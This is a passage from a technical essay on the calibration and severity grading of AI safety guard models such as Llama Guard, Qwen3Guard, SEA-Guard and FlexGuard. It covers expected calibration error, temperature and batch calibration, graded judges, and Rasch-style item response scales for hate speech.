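By Bayes' rule, the log-likelihood ratio equals the log-odds that the text is unsafe if half of all texts are unsafe. LLaDA-Guard had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.0875 on seven datasets it had not trained on, the lowest of 13 guard models and slightly below Llama Guard 3's 0.0951. LLaDA-Guard's ECE on individual datasets ranged from 0.02 to 0.16. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, Llama Guard 3's ECE was less than half of LLaDA-Guard's.

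Lek and colleagues also followed up on the blank-response problem by attaching the same 250 safe responses first to safe prompts and then to unsafe ones. The unsafe probability rose by an average of 0.39 for Qwen3Guard and 0.29 for WildGuard, but only 0.10 for LLaDA-Guard. It barely changed for ShieldGemma and NVIDIA's NemoGuard, which have separate instructions for judging responses, so this fault seems fixable.

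Combining these figures into one ranking would be a mistake, because different studies report different errors for the same model. For Llama Guard 3 on OpenAI's dataset, Liu and colleagues reported an ECE of 13.9% and Lek and colleagues reported 7.1%. The gap is wider for the smallest Qwen3Guard model, for which Lek and colleagues reported 28.8% and *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reported 4.5%. Lek and colleagues used the model's "strict" mode, which may explain much of that difference.

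The evidence on the strongest general-purpose judges is also incomplete, because companies often don't release these models' token probabilities. Hu could not compute this kind of ECE for GPT-5.4 mini, nor could Pham and colleagues for GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Scores stuck at 0 or 1

Some newer guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) compared one of these with ResponseGuard, a smaller model that returns a score directly. Both can read images as well as text. ResponseGuard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3%, while 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were 0 or 1. When Na set the cut-off so that only 1% of harmless cases were flagged, the reasoning guard's recall fell to about a tenth of its original level.

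The two guards differ in more than their use of reasoning, so this comparison can't isolate the cause. In a more controlled test, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (*Reasoning's Razor*, 2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as a safety judge and ran it with and without written reasoning. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but with false alarms limited to 1%, the judge caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

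Chegini and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning after each token to read the score at that point. In one example, the probability of "unsafe" for a harmless prompt rose from 9% to 99% during the reasoning. This is probably because the written reasoning nearly determines the verdict. Once a model has written that a request seeks dangerous information, "unsafe" is the obvious next word. The resulting probability then measures how clearly the verdict follows from the reasoning, and reflects little of the uncertainty about the text being judged.

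A researcher could recover some of this uncertainty by running the judge many times and averaging the scores. If half of the runs ended in "unsafe", the average would be about 0.5. Averaging is unlikely to help much with the reasoning guard Na studied, because two runs on the same text case gave the same verdict 97.5% of the time.

When scores saturate, they can't be read as degrees of harm. If an insult, a credible threat and a recipe for nerve gas all score 1.000, they can't be ranked by score, and no later correction can separate scores that are exactly equal.

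Rounding sometimes hides differences between scores. Log-odds of 8 and 16 both become probabilities of 1.000 when rounded to three decimal places, so it is better to store the log-odds. But the software may not return enough information to calculate them. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a study of AI agents' memory, reports this problem with a judge that checked evidence rather than safety. For one model, Gemma, between 84% and 99% of scores were at the lowest value the software could return. When the researchers recovered exact probabilities for a sample, the losing label had a median probability of 10⁻¹⁰, which corresponds to log-odds of about 23. Exact values would let a researcher rank texts with tied scores, but a difference between log-odds of 20 and 25 might have nothing to do with how harmful the texts are.

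### Three ways to correct the scores

Temperature scaling is the standard fix for overconfidence. A researcher computes the judge's log-odds for a set of texts with known labels, then finds the number T, called the temperature, that makes the correct labels most probable when every log-odds value is divided by T. The researcher then divides the log-odds of new texts by the same T. With T = 2, log-odds of 4 become 2, and the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.88. A temperature above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that this method was often the most effective of those it tested.

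Contextual calibration is meant to correct a judge's general bias towards one label without using labelled texts. That bias can depend on trivial details of the instructions. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the share of immoral actions that OLMo-2-7B missed in one benchmark fell from 80% to 2%, while its false alarms rose from 3% to 73%.

To measure this leaning, a researcher gives the judge a blank input and records the probability of each label. For Llama Guard, these were 0.245 for "unsafe" and 0.755 for "safe". The researcher then divides a text's probabilities by the corresponding blank-input probabilities and rescales the results to sum to 1. A text with an unsafe probability of 0.30 gets 0.30/0.245 = 1.22 for "unsafe" and 0.70/0.755 = 0.93 for "safe", which become 0.57 and 0.43. The correction adds 1.13 to every text's log-odds of "unsafe".

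The method assumes that an unbiased judge would give a blank input equal probabilities. That makes sense for many classification tasks, but a blank message is safe, and a safety judge should rate it so. WildGuard gave a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe. Correcting for this adds about 5.3 to the log-odds that any prompt is unsafe, which raises an unsafe probability of 0.01 to 0.67. Liu and colleagues' results are consistent with this shift toward unsafe. The correction reduced WildGuard's ECE almost to zero on two datasets that contain only harmful prompts, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's dataset, where most prompts are harmless.

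*Calibrate Before Use* (2021) reports that the choice of blank input also matters, though many choices work well. Choosing one is harder for tasks that involve two texts. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a model used to judge whether one text follows from another. When both texts were "N/A", the model was biased towards answering yes, apparently because they matched. Blank inputs could cause a similar problem for a judge that reads both a prompt and a response.

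Batch calibration replaces the blank input with a batch of real, unlabelled texts. The researcher averages the judge's probabilities over the batch, divides each text's probabilities by those averages, and rescales as before. If the average unsafe probability is 0.70, a text that scored 0.70 now gets 0.70/0.70 = 1 for "unsafe" and 0.30/0.30 = 1 for "safe", so its new score is 0.50.

Batch calibration works best if the batch contains about as many unsafe texts as safe ones. Otherwise it corrects for a real excess of harmful content as if it were a bias. On a set of 100 prompts that were all harmful, it raised Llama Guard 3's expected calibration error (ECE) from 7.6% to 24.9%.

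In Liu and colleagues' tests, contextual calibration reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts for five of six guards, and temperature scaling reduced it on responses for eight of nine. Most of the improvements were small. The best-calibrated response judge, MD-Judge, got worse under all three calibration methods tested, and contextual calibration raised its ECE from 11.4% to 33.3%.

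### Why the corrections never change the ranking

For a judge with two labels, all three methods are versions of the same formula:

new log-odds = old log-odds / T + c

Temperature scaling sets T and leaves c at zero, while contextual and batch calibration set c and leave T at 1. Platt scaling, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes as a more flexible relative of temperature scaling, sets both. As long as T is positive and both numbers are the same for every text, the correction keeps the texts in the same order by log-odds, so the AUROC doesn't change.

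Unlike changing c, changing the temperature T can't move a text across the 0.5 cut-off, because dividing the log-odds by a positive number never changes their sign. With a temperature of about 9, Hu reduced Llama-3.1-8B's ECE from 36.8% to 11.8%. The model still flagged the same 85% of harmless texts, but with much less confidence.

Batch calibration fixes c only within a batch. If researchers corrected one chatbot's responses in one batch and another chatbot's responses in a second batch, each batch would have its own c, and the correction would remove much of the difference they wanted to measure.

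Even a fixed correction can change a comparison of averages. In the earlier example of two chatbots, A's responses both scored 0.70, while B's scored 0.999 and 0.20, so B looked safer with a mean of 0.60. With a temperature of 3, A's responses both score 0.57 and B's score 0.91 and 0.39. B's mean is now 0.65, so A looks safer, although the order of the individual responses hasn't changed. A temperature of 3 is realistic, since Hu's best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0.

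If the corrected probabilities are accurate, the new means are better estimates of how often each chatbot breaks the policy, but not of how much harm it does. The correction multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another, which is the kind of relabelling that Stevens allowed on an interval scale. It therefore doesn't change whether equal steps in log-odds are equal steps in harm.

### Calibration depends on the mix of texts

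A judge can be calibrated on one collection of texts and badly off on another. One cause is a change in the share of unsafe texts, which also distorted Perspective's scores. If the share changes from π to π′ but the unsafe and safe texts are otherwise of the same kinds, the correct adjustment is

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln[π′/(1 − π′)] − ln[π/(1 − π)]

Half of the texts in Hu's benchmark are harmful. If a judge is calibrated on that mix but used on live traffic in which 1 message in 100 is harmful, its scores will be too high. A score of 0.95, for example, should be about 0.16. An operator who knows the new share of harmful messages can correct the scores by adding a single constant, in this case −4.6, to their log-odds.

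A change in the kinds of texts is harder to correct. A judge might give a score of 0.8 to 100 insults, of which 95 break the policy, and to 100 medical questions, of which 65 do. It would be calibrated on the whole collection, because 160 of the 200 texts break the policy. But on a medical website the same score would mean a 65% chance, and on a gaming forum it might mean 95%. One constant can't correct both groups, because the scores are too low for the insults and too high for the medical questions. The same problem can occur with texts in two languages.

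Pham and colleagues found a severe case of this when they changed the format of the input. The smallest Qwen3Guard model had ECEs of 2% to 9% on ordinary prompts and responses, but 49% on logs of AI agents using software tools and about 40% on two benchmarks with custom policies. They then trained a new version on 1,000 cases, each written in several formats, with a penalty for confidence that didn't match its reliability across those formats. The average ECE on the same three benchmarks fell to 8%. Using temperature scaling instead of the penalty reduced it only to 18%. But the training cases were partly synthetic, and the team does not claim that the improvement extends to entirely new kinds of harm.

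Differences in the mix also help explain why temperature scaling worked much better for Hu than for Liu and colleagues. Hu chose each model's temperature on half of the benchmark and tested it on the other half, so both halves contained the same kinds of texts. This reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Liu and colleagues chose the temperature on one small dataset and applied it to all the others. For Llama Guard on the WildGuard prompts, that temperature reduced ECE only from 28.6% to 26.0%, while one chosen using 100 labelled examples from the same source as the prompts reduced it to 19.9%. For Llama Guard 3 on the WildGuard responses, the temperature from the small dataset raised ECE from 11.1% to 13.0%, while one chosen on examples from the same source as the responses reduced it to 8.6%. Anyone who wants usable probabilities should therefore label some of their own texts and use them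 to choose the temperature.

Better training may reduce the need for corrections. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes guard models trained to score reworded versions of a text consistently. Although calibration wasn't a training goal, they were at least as well calibrated as the original models were after temperature scaling.

### A calibrated score need not be graded

Suppose 30% of the texts in a collection are unsafe, and a judge gives every text a score of 0.30. The judge is perfectly calibrated, since 30% of the texts with that score are unsafe, but it is useless because it doesn't separate safe texts from unsafe ones. Its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. The Brier score depends on separation as well as calibration, so this judge would get 0.21, while a perfect judge would get 0.

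Real models show a milder version of this. Hu asked each general-purpose model to state its confidence from 1 to 10. For all six models, the stated confidence was better calibrated than the token probability but worse at picking out the model's own errors. Hu also simulated sending the least confident half of each model's decisions to a human reviewer. The error rate on the remaining half fell only from 32% to 25% for OLMo-2-7B, which had one of the two lowest ECEs, but from 17% to 8% for Gemma-2-9B, which had a higher ECE.

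A judge can separate safe from unsafe texts perfectly without its scores showing how harmful each text is. A judge that gives 1 to every text that breaks the policy and 0 to every other text has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 1, but it gives a mild insult and a bomb recipe the same score if both break the policy.

The probability reading conflicts with the amount reading. In a calibrated judge, a score between 0 and 1 reflects uncertainty about whether the text breaks the policy. As judges get better at applying a clear policy, that uncertainty shrinks and more of their scores should move towards 0 or 1. Making a judge a better classifier can therefore make its scores less useful as a measure of degree. The intermediate scores of today's judges might still follow severity if worse texts are also easier to recognise as violations. Calibration tests can't establish this, because they only use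 "safe" and "unsafe" labels.

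## Do higher scores go with worse content?

Testing whether a judge gives worse content higher scores requires texts that people have graded for severity. A researcher runs the judge on these texts and checks whether its scores rise with the grades, for example whether a bomb recipe scores above an insult when both break the policy.

The usual summary is a rank correlation. Spearman's coefficient replaces each grade and each score with its position in the order, then correlates the positions. Without ties, the formula is

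ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a text's two positions and n is the number of texts. Suppose people grade five texts from 1 to 5, and a judge scores them 0.02, 0.10, 0.90, 0.97 and 0.99. The two orders match, so ρ is 1. If the third and fifth texts swapped scores, ρ would drop to 0.6. Pearson's coefficient uses the values themselves. It is 0.90 for the original scores, because they bunch near 0 and 1 instead of rising in equal steps.

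A high rank correlation between a judge's scores and severity over a whole collection can come almost entirely from separating safe texts from unsafe ones, so it is limited evidence that the scores reflect degrees of harm. For example, suppose a collection has equal numbers of texts in five tiers of severity, and a judge gives 0 to every text in the lowest two tiers and 1 to the rest. The judge doesn't distinguish between tiers within either group, yet its scores have a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with the tiers (tied texts share an average rank).

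A researcher can learn more by sorting the texts into bands by human grade and comparing the scores in neighbouring bands. If the scores overlap heavily, a text's score is a poor guide to its band. The researcher can also ask people to pick the worse text in each of a set of pairs, then count how often the judge's scores agree with their choices. Raters comparing pairs don't need to agree on what "3 out of 5" means.

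### A test on cultural taboos

*SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) compared guard models' unsafe probabilities with graded human labels. SEA-Guard is also the name of the team's own family of guard models for Southeast Asia. The texts came from the benchmark in *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), which is built from lists of things not to do in Indonesia, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. The prompts ask a chatbot to encourage these acts, explain how to do them, or present them as good manners, and GPT-4o wrote the responses. Each country has 430 prompt–response pairs, half in English and half in a local language, making 3,010 in total.

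Four annotators labelled each pair as safe, sensitive or harmful. For the comparison with guard models, each text had a human grade between 0 and 1, and the team divided that range into three equal bands.

SEA-Guard's scores correlated more strongly with the human grades, by both Spearman and Pearson, than the scores from Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma did. Those three guards gave substantially overlapping scores to texts in different bands, and Tasawong and colleagues warn that the guards tend to underrate texts in the highest band. Every model, including SEA-Guard, struggled with the middle band.

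The earlier benchmark paper supports the same conclusion. Tasawong and colleagues expected sensitive texts to get middling scores, but the three judges they examined often scored them as clearly safe or clearly harmful. They also found that ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 reached their best F1 with a cut-off of about 0.1, so many texts that these guards scored between 0.1 and 0.5 must have been harmful.

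This is evidence against reading these guards' scores as degrees of harm, but it covers a narrow kind of harm. The annotators' guide, for example, classes a request for help with a letter to the King of Thailand criticising the government as sensitive, and a request that assumes Thai people are Buddhist as harmful. A guard model whose policy doesn't mention cultural taboos could score both near zero and still rank an insult, a threat and a bomb recipe correctly. SEA-Guard also had an advantage, since its developers had trained it on synthetic texts about the same countries' cultures. Only 172 of about 3,000 responses were labelled harmful, so there is little data on responses at the top of the scale.

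The human grades are also flawed, because a pair was labelled "sensitive" when the annotators reached no clear majority. The label therefore covers both texts that most annotators found mildly upsetting and texts that some found harmless and others found harmful. The team gives criticism of the Thai royal family as an example of a topic that divides people. A middling grade for such a text reflects disagreement and shouldn't be read as moderate harm.

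### Judges that grade

Yes-or-no labels teach a judge little about severity, so several teams have built judges that grade. An early example is StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark for jailbreaks. A general-purpose model reads a chatbot's response, decides whether it is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing − 2) / 8

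where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A response rated 4 and 5 gets 7/8, or about 0.88. The rubric measures how much help the chatbot gave, whatever the help was for. Detailed instructions for shoplifting and for making a nerve agent can both score 1.

Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. An operator can count controversial texts as unsafe (the strict reading) or as safe (the loose reading). *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both readings on public benchmarks. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, Qwen3Guard's F1 was 63.8% with the strict reading and 81.3% with the loose one. On the WildGuard prompts, the strict reading did slightly better, at 89.1% against 86.4%. The middle label is useful for fitting one guard model to several policies, but it is a doubtful midpoint on a scale of harm, because policies can disagree about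 a text for reasons other than its severity.

SEA-Guard annotates its training data with five ordered labels: safe, safe-sensitive, sensitive, sensitive-harmful and harmful. A language model reasoned about each text ten times and chose a label each time. The labels had values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the text's score was the average of the ten values. If the model chose "sensitive" six times and "sensitive-harmful" four times, the text scored 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.60. Texts that scored below 0.33 became "safe", those above 0.66 became "harmful", and the rest became "sensitive".

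This is the remedy for saturated reasoning judges described in the previous section. Agreement with human grades improved as Tasawong and colleagues increased the number of runs, and levelled off at about ten runs. But the method is more than a hundred times slower than a guard that reasons once, so the team used it only to label data. SEA-Guard's own score is still an ordinary probability of the harmful label.

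A cheaper way to get an expected value is to ask for a number and read the probabilities of all the possible answers at once. SelfGrader, a method from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, asks a general-purpose model to grade a prompt's maliciousness from 0 to 100. It takes the logits of those 101 number tokens, turns them into probabilities with a softmax, and averages the numbers with the probabilities as weights. A second instruction asks for a grade of harmlessness, and the final score is

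½ × maliciousness + ½ × (100 − harmlessness)

The full method also drops the least likely numbers before averaging. The instructions include example prompts with their scores, which anchor the scale.

SelfGrader's accuracy depends heavily on both the examples and the second question, which is about harmlessness. With Llama-3-8B as the judge, SelfGrader let through 2.5% of jailbreak prompts and wrongly blocked 1.9% of harmless ones. It let through 70.3% of the jailbreaks without the examples, and blocked 29.3% of the harmless prompts without the harmlessness question.

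These results concern a single cut-off, so they don't show whether a prompt that scores 90 is worse than one that scores 70. Zhang and colleagues prove that, given certain assumptions, the score stays within a fixed distance of the true grade under the chosen rubric. But that distance includes the errors in the example scores and the model's error in applying the rubric, which the theorem doesn't limit. A model error of 0.1 in the formula is enough by itself to allow the score to be off by 10 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

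### What an expected value hides

On SEA-Guard's five labels, a judge that is certain a text is "sensitive" gives it an expected value of 0.5. A judge that is split evenly between "safe" and "harmful" also gives 0.5:

- Certain of the middle label: 1 × 0.5 = 0.5
- Split between the extremes: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The first text is mildly troubling, and more information would probably not change that. The second is either fine or seriously harmful, like the earlier question about how long a sedative stays in the blood, and a human reviewer with more context could often tell which. Both texts get the label "sensitive" under SEA-Guard's rule. Reporting the standard deviation along with the average would distinguish them, since it is 0 for the first text and 0.5 for the second.

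The expected value also depends on the numbers that the developers assign to the labels. Suppose a judge gives text A a 100% chance of being "sensitive", and text B a 60% chance of being "safe" and a 40% chance of being "harmful". With equally spaced values from 0 to 1, A gets 0.5 and B gets 0.4. But if the middle label should be worth only 0.3, because most of the harm lies near the top of the scale, A gets 0.3 and B still gets 0.4. B now ranks as the worse text, even though the order of the five labels hasn't changed. Stevens's warning about averaging ordinal values therefore applies even to a single text's score, before any averaging over a benchmark.

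Equal spacing is a convenient assumption, and none of these developers derived it from evidence about harm. Estimating the spacing would take a model of how people use the labels, such as a Rasch model.

### One score under three policies

FlexGuard gives each text a risk score from 0 to 100 that is meant to reflect severity, so that strict and lenient platforms can use the same model with different cut-offs. Its training scores came from a larger model, ByteDance's Doubao-1.6-Pro, which followed a rubric with five tiers of 20 points each: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme.

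Ding and colleagues then adjusted these scores to fit the yes-or-no labels that the training texts already had:

- For a text labelled safe: new score = 0.4 × old score
- For a text labelled unsafe: new score = 40 + 0.6 × old score

The adjustment lowers a Doubao score of 80 to 32 if the text's old label was "safe", and raises a score of 10 to 46 if the old label was "unsafe". When the old label and Doubao's score conflict, the label determines which text ranks higher, which can reverse Doubao's order. The adjustment also makes a 10-point difference in Doubao's score worth 4 points among safe texts and 6 among unsafe ones. Agreement with human labels improved slightly. The share of prompts in the same tier as the human label rose from 69.9% to 72.1%, and the share of responses rose from 63.2% to 65.1%.

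FlexGuard first learned to imitate the rubric-based reasoning and scores. Reinforcement learning then gave it a higher reward the closer its score was to the target.

The team tested it on FlexBench, a new set of 2,000 prompts and 2,000 prompt–response pairs in English. Half of the texts are benign, and the rest are split equally among the other four tiers. The strict policy allows only benign texts, the moderate policy also allows low-severity texts, and the loose policy allows moderate ones as well. The team used a validation set to choose a separate cut-off for each judge under each policy. The table gives F1 in per cent. Its last row, calculated from the mix of tiers, is the F1 of a judge that flags every text.

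| Judge | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard, prompts | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, prompts | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| FlexGuard, responses | 75.8 | 82.7 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3Guard, responses | 69.2 | 81.2 | 79.5 |
| Flags everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |

Ding and colleagues treat Qwen3Guard's drop in F1 on prompts as a sign that yes-or-no judges are brittle. Some of the drop is arithmetic, because F1 falls when unsafe texts are rarer, as they are under the loose policy. On responses, though, Qwen3Guard was weakest under the strict policy, where it scored barely better than flagging everything would. Its probabilities separated severe responses from the rest fairly well, but did poorly at separating low-severity responses from benign ones.

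Some of the other baselines look worse than they should. WildGuard's F1 on responses was 66.67% under the strict policy and 54.55% under the moderate one, exactly what it would get by flagging every response. Under the loose policy it reached 74.61%, and the cut-off used there would have given an F1 of at least 56% under the moderate policy. The search for a moderate cut-off evidently went wrong, so WildGuard's scores don't fully explain its poor results.

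Three F1 figures also don't establish that a judge makes fine distinctions in severity. A judge that outputs only yes or no, but perfectly separates low from moderate severity, would have an F1 of about 86% under the strict policy, 100% under the moderate one and 80% under the loose one. FlexGuard's F1 is higher than that only on responses under the loose policy.

The strongest evidence for graded training comes from the team's own ablations, which started from the same base model and changed the training:

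| Training | Mean F1, prompts | Mean F1, responses |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no labels | 64.3 | 64.6 |
| Random scores, low for "safe" and high for "unsafe" | 64.6 | 58.5 |
| Doubao's adjusted scores | 77.9 | 77.7 |
| Full FlexGuard | 81.8 | 80.3 |

The scores in the second row filled the range from 0 to 100 but carried no information beyond the yes-or-no labels, and they brought no real improvement. Giving a judge a continuous scale doesn't make it distinguish degrees of harm, but training it on graded judgements does help, at least on a benchmark that uses the same five tiers as the training rubric.

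### Scores five points apart and fifty points apart

*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeAtlas Guard, which assesses images along with the requests and responses about them. The judge predicts one of five ordered levels, from "safe core" to "unsafe core", and a score from 0 to 100.

For each case, its ordinal predictor estimates the chance that the true level lies above each of the four boundaries between levels. If those chances are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, subtracting each from the one before it, starting from 1 and ending at 0, gives the five levels probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. The expected level is 1 plus the sum of the four chances, or 3.1. Rescaling so that level 1 is 0 and level 5 is 100 gives a score of 52.5. In training, the team also spread each label over the neighbouring levels, so that mistaking level 4 for level 5 was penalised less than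 mistaking level 1 for level 5. An ordinary classifier would penalise both mistakes equally.

The 8B version predicted the exact level for 71.5% of the held-out cases and came within one level for 96.6%, but the labels for those cases came mostly from other models. When five people assigned levels to a separate set of 600 cases, the predictor matched their most common answer 59.8% of the time and came within one level for 91.7% of cases. If all five levels were equally common, always guessing the middle one would come within one level 60% of the time. So the predictor rarely confuses the two ends of the scale, but it misses the exact level in about two cases out of five.

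Wang and colleagues also asked five people to compare 600 pairs and say which case was riskier, with ties allowed. The results depended heavily on how far apart the two scores were:

| Gap between scores | People agreed with the order | People called a tie | People chose the reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 points | 34.4% | 37.5% | 28.1% |
| 5 to 15 | 52.5% | 27.8% | 19.7% |
| 15 to 30 | 86.8% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
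| 30 to 50 | 90.8% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| 50 or more | 96.6% | 0.7% | 2.7% |

When two responses' scores differed by less than 5 points, people who thought one was worse agreed with the scores only 55% of the time, close to chance. When the gap was 15 points or more, they nearly always agreed. Someone who wants to know which of two responses is worse can therefore rely on scores of 80 and 30, but not on scores of 52 and 49.

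Benchmarks usually compare averages, and averaging over many responses can make a small difference meaningful if the errors in individual scores are random. But averaging doesn't remove an error that affects one chatbot's responses more than another's. The pair test checks only the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure the size of the steps between them.

### Who graded the training data?

A judge can only learn the kind of severity its labels record. In most of these projects, another model supplied the labels and people checked a sample of them.

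| Judge | Source of the graded labels | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| SEA-Guard | A language model, over ten runs per text | Native speakers reviewed 3,200 training texts; comparison with human grades on the cultural benchmark |
| FlexGuard | Doubao-1.6-Pro, adjusted to existing yes-or-no labels | 1,000 texts that people labelled from scratch; people also corrected a model's draft labels for FlexBench |
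| SafeAtlas Guard | For requests and responses, agreement among three guard models; for images, two GPT models | 600 cases with human levels and 600 pairs |

SafeAtlas's levels for requests and responses are the furthest from a grade of severity. The team ran Qwen3Guard, GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4 on each request and response. The three verdicts can combine in 12 ways, which the team sorted into five levels by how often cases with each combination were unsafe in two existing datasets. "Unsafe core" means that all three guards called a case unsafe, so it includes both an obvious insult and an obvious bomb recipe. A veiled threat that splits the guards lands in the middle, however serious it is. The threshold-and-noise argument fails for these guards, as it does for human raters, when some texts are more ambiguous than others.

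The human comparisons partly support reading higher scores as worse content. People's choices followed the order of the scores, and the predictor agreed with people more often than its training labels did (59.8% exact agreement against 52.5%). Learning from 1.5 million examples apparently smoothed out some of the guards' individual mistakes, but it could not correct mistakes that all three guards share.

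The published correlation with human severity for FlexGuard was measured on the scores of its teacher, Doubao. Those scores had a Spearman correlation with the human tiers of 0.83 for prompts and 0.81 for responses. This is slightly lower than the 0.87 of the imaginary judge that only divides five equal-sized tiers into two groups, without error, so the correlation alone can't show that Doubao grades well among the unsafe texts. The choice of teacher also matters, since GPT-5, following the same rubric, put only 51.8% of prompts in the same tier as the human annotators, compared with 69.9% for Doubao.

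FlexBench's own labels also deserve some caution. A model proposed a category and a tier for each text, with reasons, and annotators verified or corrected the proposal, which raised their speed from about 25 texts an hour to 90. People who see a plausible answer first tend to accept it, so these labels are probably closer to the model's proposals than labels made from scratch would be. A judge trained on model grades could then score well partly because the test labels share the same bias. A fairer test would have people grade the texts without seeing any model's answer, and would report how well the judge's scores follow those grades among the unsafe texts alone.

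## Can harmfulness be placed on a single scale?

SEA-Guard, FlexGuard and SafeAtlas Guard put every kind of harm on one scale. That makes sense only if harmfulness has a single dimension, so that for any two texts, either one is worse or they are equally bad. Suppose it has two dimensions, offence and help to criminals. A vicious insult might rate 3 for offence and 0 for help, and a polite guide to card fraud the reverse. To give each text a single score, a judge has to convert offence into help at some rate, and that rate determines which text looks worse. A judge trained on "safe" and "unsafe" labels learns a rate even if its developers never chose one.

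### How item response theory tests for one dimension

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that psychologists use to analyse tests. It predicts each answer from a hidden trait of the respondent and the properties of the question, or item. A common version is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the respondent's level of the trait, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of passing rises around that difficulty. A respondent one unit above an item's difficulty passes 88% of the time if a is 2, but 62% of the time if a is 0.5.

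If one trait explains all the answers, then among respondents with the same θ, passing one item is unrelated to passing another. Any correlation that remains within such a group is a sign of another dimension. For example, if chatbots with the same overall θ still differ in how consistently they refuse requests about fraud, fraud may need its own dimension. Researchers usually fit models with different numbers of traits and compare how well they predict answers left out of the fitting. This is a fairer test than comparing fit to the original answers, which nearly always improves when traits are added.

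This requires several answers per respondent, so when the "respondents" are texts, a researcher has to ask several questions about each one.

### A scale for hate speech

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, placed 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit on a single scale of hate speech. They had 11,143 American crowdworkers answer ten questions about each comment they saw, such as whether it was insulting, whether it dehumanised a group and whether it called for violence. The scale runs from supportive speech to calls for genocide.

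The team used a many-facet Rasch model, which separates the properties of the comment from those of the question and the rater:

ln(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

The left side is the log-odds of a rater choosing label k over the next milder label, k − 1. On the right side:

- θ is the comment's position on the scale, with higher values for more hateful comments.
- δ is the difficulty of the item. It is higher for "calls for genocide" than for "insulting", because a comment has to be worse to earn a yes.
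- α is the rater's reluctance to choose hateful labels.
- τ_k is the extra difficulty of the step from label k − 1 to label k.

Rasch researchers call α "severity", by analogy with a severe examiner who gives low marks. Here, a "severe" rater is less likely to rate something as hateful, so "reluctance" is a less confusing name.

Suppose a comment has θ = 1 and the item, whether the comment is humiliating, has δ = 1. The labels are "disagree" (0), "neither" (1) and "agree" (2), with steps of τ₁ = −1 and τ₂ = 1. A strict rater, who calls things hateful readily, has α = −2, and a lenient one has α = 2. The model gives these probabilities:

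| Rater | Disagree (0) | Neither (1) | Agree (2) | Expected label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 1.71 |
| Lenient | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.29 |

The strict rater will probably choose "agree" and the lenient one "disagree". If they do, their labels add up to 2, and the best estimate of θ is the value at which the expected labels have the same sum. That value is 1 (1.71 + 0.29), so the estimate stays at 1 even though the raters disagree. Two average raters (α = 0) who both chose "neither" would give the same estimate. A single "neither" would give an estimate of −1 if it came from the strict rater and 3 if it came from the lenient one.

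Kennedy and colleagues argue that raters with different values of α ought to give different labels and that each rater's consistency is what matters, although researchers often treat disagreement between raters as a flaw in the data. To compare raters, Kennedy's team gave each one six comments from a shared reference set and 20 others.

The comments' scores had a reliability of 94%, enough to distinguish five or six levels of hatefulness. Jigsaw's toxicity score correlated at only 0.66 with the new scale, and its "identity attack" score at only 0.42. A language model that the team trained on its own data reached 0.84. The comparison puts Jigsaw's scores at a disadvantage because they were never meant to rank supportive speech, but it shows how much a widely used score can differ from a carefully built scale.

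### Why θ might be an interval measure

The terms in the Rasch formula are added together, so if one comment's θ is 1 higher than another's, its odds of getting the more hateful of two neighbouring labels are e (about 2.72) times as high. This holds for every rater, every item and every part of the scale, so a unit of θ always means the same thing, unlike a rise of 0.1 in an unsafe probability.

The claim assumes that all the items measure the same trait and discriminate equally well, which is why the formula has no a. It also assumes that each rater's reluctance is the same for every item and every comment. The earlier threshold-and-noise argument similarly assumed equal noise and a fixed threshold.

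When data contradict these assumptions, Rasch researchers usually revise the items or remove inconsistent raters instead of making the formula more flexible. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), a later analysis of the same ratings, uses a version that merges some of the answer options for eight of the ten items. Five of those items kept only two options, so raters' finer distinctions were lost on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide.

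No amount of rating data can test one further assumption. The formula can also be written with multiplication:

p_k / p_(k−1) = e^θ / (e^δ × e^α × e^τ_k)

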